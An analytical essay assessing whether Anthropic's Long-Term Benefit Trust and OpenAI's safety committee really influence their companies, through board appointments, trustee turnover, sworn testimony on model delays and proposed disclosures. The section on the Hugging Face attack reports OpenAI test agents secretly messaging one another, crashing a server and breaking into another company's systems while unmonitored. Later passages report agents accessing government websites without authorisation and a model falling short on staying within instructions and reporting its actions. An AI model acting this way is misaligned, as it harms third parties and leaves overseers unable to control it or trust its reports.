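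Nothing suggests that management opposed any of the four appointments. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, publicly praised Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan when they joined. Liddell had helped take General Motors public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). He joined about four months before Anthropic confidentially filed for its own listing. A company preparing to sell shares would have wanted a director with that experience even if it had no trust.

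The trustees seem to have looked for experienced leaders with an interest in public causes, and none of the four appointees made his career in AI safety. Shah, the Trust's chair, said the trustees chose Hastings for his leadership, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines. Regulators can refuse to approve a medicine, so he may be more used than most executives to waiting for evidence of safety.

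Shah has described the Trust's role as appointing directors who will balance Anthropic's commitments to shareholders and to its mission. These appointments fit that description, but they don't show whether the trustees would appoint someone management disliked, because as far as outsiders know, they have never tried to.

### Who the trustees are

The Trust is meant to have five trustees, but it never had more than four between late January and late October 2026.

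- On 21 January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, two of the founding trustees, had finished their terms. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the same day.
- In July, Ben Bernanke joined Cuéllar, Shah and Richard Fontaine, as Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports. Anthropic still planned to add a fifth trustee.
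- On 4 August, Cuéllar left to work for Anthropic.
- On 21 October, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs filled one of the two empty seats.

The Trust therefore seems to have had only three members in the spring, when its appointees became a majority of the board. If the trustees decide by majority vote, two of them could have chosen four of Anthropic's seven directors.

Shah is the only founding trustee left. The founders who have left include Bahl, who runs the global health charity Evidence Action, and Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that has long worked on risks from AI. They also include the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Their successors come from foreign policy, law, economics and physics. In its account of the Trust, Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, but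 none of the four in office in late October was known mainly for work on it.

Stubbs may partly fill this gap. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and he advises the US government on defence and technology. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Stubbs uses AI in his research every day and has written about how to reproduce results when a model gives different answers to the same question. A scientist with that experience should be able to judge whether a safety test supports the conclusions managers draw from it.

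Cuéllar's departure raises a different problem. He had helped lead a study that informed SB 53, California's advanced AI safety law, so he knew more about regulating AI than most of his fellow trustees. After less than seven months as a trustee, he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

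There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and someone who hopes to work there has a reason not to annoy its president. Anthropic could remove this incentive by agreeing not to hire trustees for several years after they leave the trust.

### What the trustees advise

Anthropic says the trustees also advise its board and executives, and CNA reports that this advice covers major decisions about AI's risks and its effects on society. Popular AI notes that, according to the registration statement, they have no authority over strategy or daily management. Executives are therefore free to ignore the advice. None of these descriptions includes an example of a decision that the advice changed.

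Trustees can get to know managers before taking up the role. In a statement Anthropic published when he joined, Fontaine said that conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the Trust's team had convinced him that Anthropic took the challenges of AI seriously. Such conversations help candidates decide whether to accept, but they also let executives learn which candidates are likely to cause them trouble.

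The trustees may have encouraged some of Anthropic's costly choices in 2026, such as limiting access to Mythos Preview and keeping its limits on military use. The dispute over those limits led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic's technology. If executives already wanted to do these things, the trustees' support didn't change the decisions, although it may have made them easier to defend to investors.

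### OpenAI's safety committee and its two delays

The best evidence that an overseer has changed a developer's plans comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that in November 2025, shortly after OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter refused to tell the Associated Press whether the safety committee he chairs had ever halted or changed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential.

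Six months later he answered a similar question under oath. According to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that on many other occasions it had held up a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

A formal request suggests that OpenAI would otherwise have released the model sooner, so the committee probably changed the timing. It is less clear why managers didn't resist. They may have known the committee could stop them, they may have agreed with it, or the delays may have been too short to matter. In his published testimony, Kolter doesn't say which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee wanted OpenAI to fix.

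The requests may also predate the present structure. OpenAI set up the committee before the restructuring, and Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers it already had. The committee had four members at that time, and all but Kolter sat on the company's board. Christiano became the second member from outside that board when he joined in September 2026.

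### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, and they were supposed to have no contact with one another. Not For Private Gain describe several earlier points at which OpenAI could have stopped them:

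- **May:** The agents began exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed but did not understand how serious this was.
- **27 June:** Staff linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server.
- **7 July:** After fixing the fault, OpenAI resumed the tests.

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The system OpenAI uses to monitor its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

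By early September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the warning signs. Either the committee did not know and could not have intervened, or it knew and let the tests continue. The attack happened before OpenAI released the models, so a review of only finished models would have come too late. The committee's powers also cover development, but it needs prompt reports to use them.

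OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack. This gives the committee a clear task, but its members work part-time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in early September. Its known hires work mainly on grants and general operations. One of them, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, leads the Foundation's grants for making society more resilient to AI.

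Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, seems to see the Foundation mainly as a charity that gives money away. Asked at the Musk trial whether it had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research rather than oversight, but he did not mention the Foundation's responsibility for checking the company's safety decisions.

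### Who slowed OpenAI down?

| Decision in 2026 | Who took it, according to public accounts | Best evidence | Did an overseer overrule management? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two requests to delay models (made by May) | Safety committee | Kolter's sworn testimony | Possibly, but he recalled no resistance |
| Slower training in August | OpenAI's management | Company announcement | No sign of it |
| Pause in training the most advanced models in September | OpenAI's management | Company statement | No sign of it |
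| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September | OpenAI's management, after researchers raised concerns | Statement by a named executive | No sign of it |

OpenAI paused some training and testing in August as its Astra model approached what the company calls a critical level of hacking ability. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and said it would slow training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run ten days later.

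In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It then paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident that it had better safeguards, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Beaumont attributes the decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

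The committee may have asked for some of these steps, or managers may have expected it to. But the companies' statements and the press reports attribute them to management and staff. Kolter's two requests can't explain the decisions, because he testified in May. The decisions are evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes accept a delay, but not that the Foundation can impose one.

The release of the earlier Astra model would be a better test of the committee. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, did not specify safeguards for models with critical abilities, though OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level. By early September, OpenAI had classed Astra as critical in cybersecurity and was going ahead with plans to release it, but it had not updated the framework since April 2025. The framework also did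 not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

OpenAI had safeguards for Astra, including isolated test environments and extra monitoring, and the committee may have judged them sufficient. But Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising safeguards it should have settled in advance. The committee's reasons for letting the release proceed, or any conditions it set, would reveal more about its independence than a delay that management chose.

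### Two readings of silence

Supporters of these arrangements can argue that a good overseer seldom has to act in public, because managers agree to its demands in private. The OpenAI committee's requests might still be secret if Musk had not sued, and the trustees at Anthropic have never had to testify about what they do.

Sceptics can reply that the silence could also mean the overseers are doing nothing. The long vacancy on Anthropic's board and Cuéllar's move into management are consistent with this view, though neither proves it.

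Silence has also made it easy to assume that OpenAI is keeping its promises. Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments OpenAI made to California and Delaware. It rated the company compliant with five and "presumed compliant" with another eight, usually because it had found no sign of a breach. For example, it presumed that OpenAI's leaders were meeting the attorneys general regularly, although nothing about the meetings was public.

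A simple calculation shows how little silence reveals. Suppose an overseer is equally likely to be effective or ineffective. Let *q*₁ be the chance that an effective overseer would have avoided any public clash so far, and *q*₀ the chance that an ineffective one would have. If there has been no clash, the chance that the overseer is effective is:

*q*₁ ÷ (*q*₁ + *q*₀)

With invented values of 80% for *q*₁ and 95% for *q*₀, considering the silence changes the answer only from 50% to 46%.

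Minutes of private meetings could reveal much more. Suppose the minutes for 70% of effective overseers, but only 10% of ineffective ones, would show managers changing a plan after an objection. If the chance that an overseer is effective starts at 50%, finding such a change would raise it to 88%, and finding none would lower it to 25%.

The two bodies deserve different judgements. Kolter's testimony makes it likely that OpenAI's committee has had some influence over when the company releases models, though perhaps not over how it tests them. There is no comparable evidence for Anthropic's trustees. They have had fewer chances to show influence because they choose directors instead of approving releases, but the one thing they plainly could have done in the summer of 2026 was fill a board seat.

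### Disclosures that would settle it

| Disclosure | What would suggest quiet influence | What would suggest none |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, with objections and management's replies | Managers changed plans after an objection | Overseers heard presentations and objected to nothing |
| Reasons for appointments, including who proposed each candidate | The overseers found candidates themselves or rejected management's | Management proposed everyone they chose |
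| Reason for a long vacancy | The trustees turned down candidates whom management favoured | Nobody was searching seriously |
| Details of each requested delay | The company gave up a planned release date | The company was going to wait anyway |
| Dates on which overseers learned of incidents | Before managers decided how to respond | Afterwards, or from the press |
| Advice on changes to safety policies | The final version differs from management's draft because of it | The overseers saw only the final version |

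Not For Private Gain have asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report on its mission what the committee did before the Hugging Face attack, when it has delayed a release, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. They also want figures for the committee's staff and funding, so that outsiders can track them from year to year. The report had not appeared by early September.

Publishing full minutes immediately could reveal security weaknesses, and managers may tell overseers less if they expect the press to quote them. Companies could instead publish the minutes after a year or two, with sensitive details removed, or show them to an independent reviewer.

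California's attorney general may already have learned some of the answers about OpenAI in private meetings with members of a Foundation committee.
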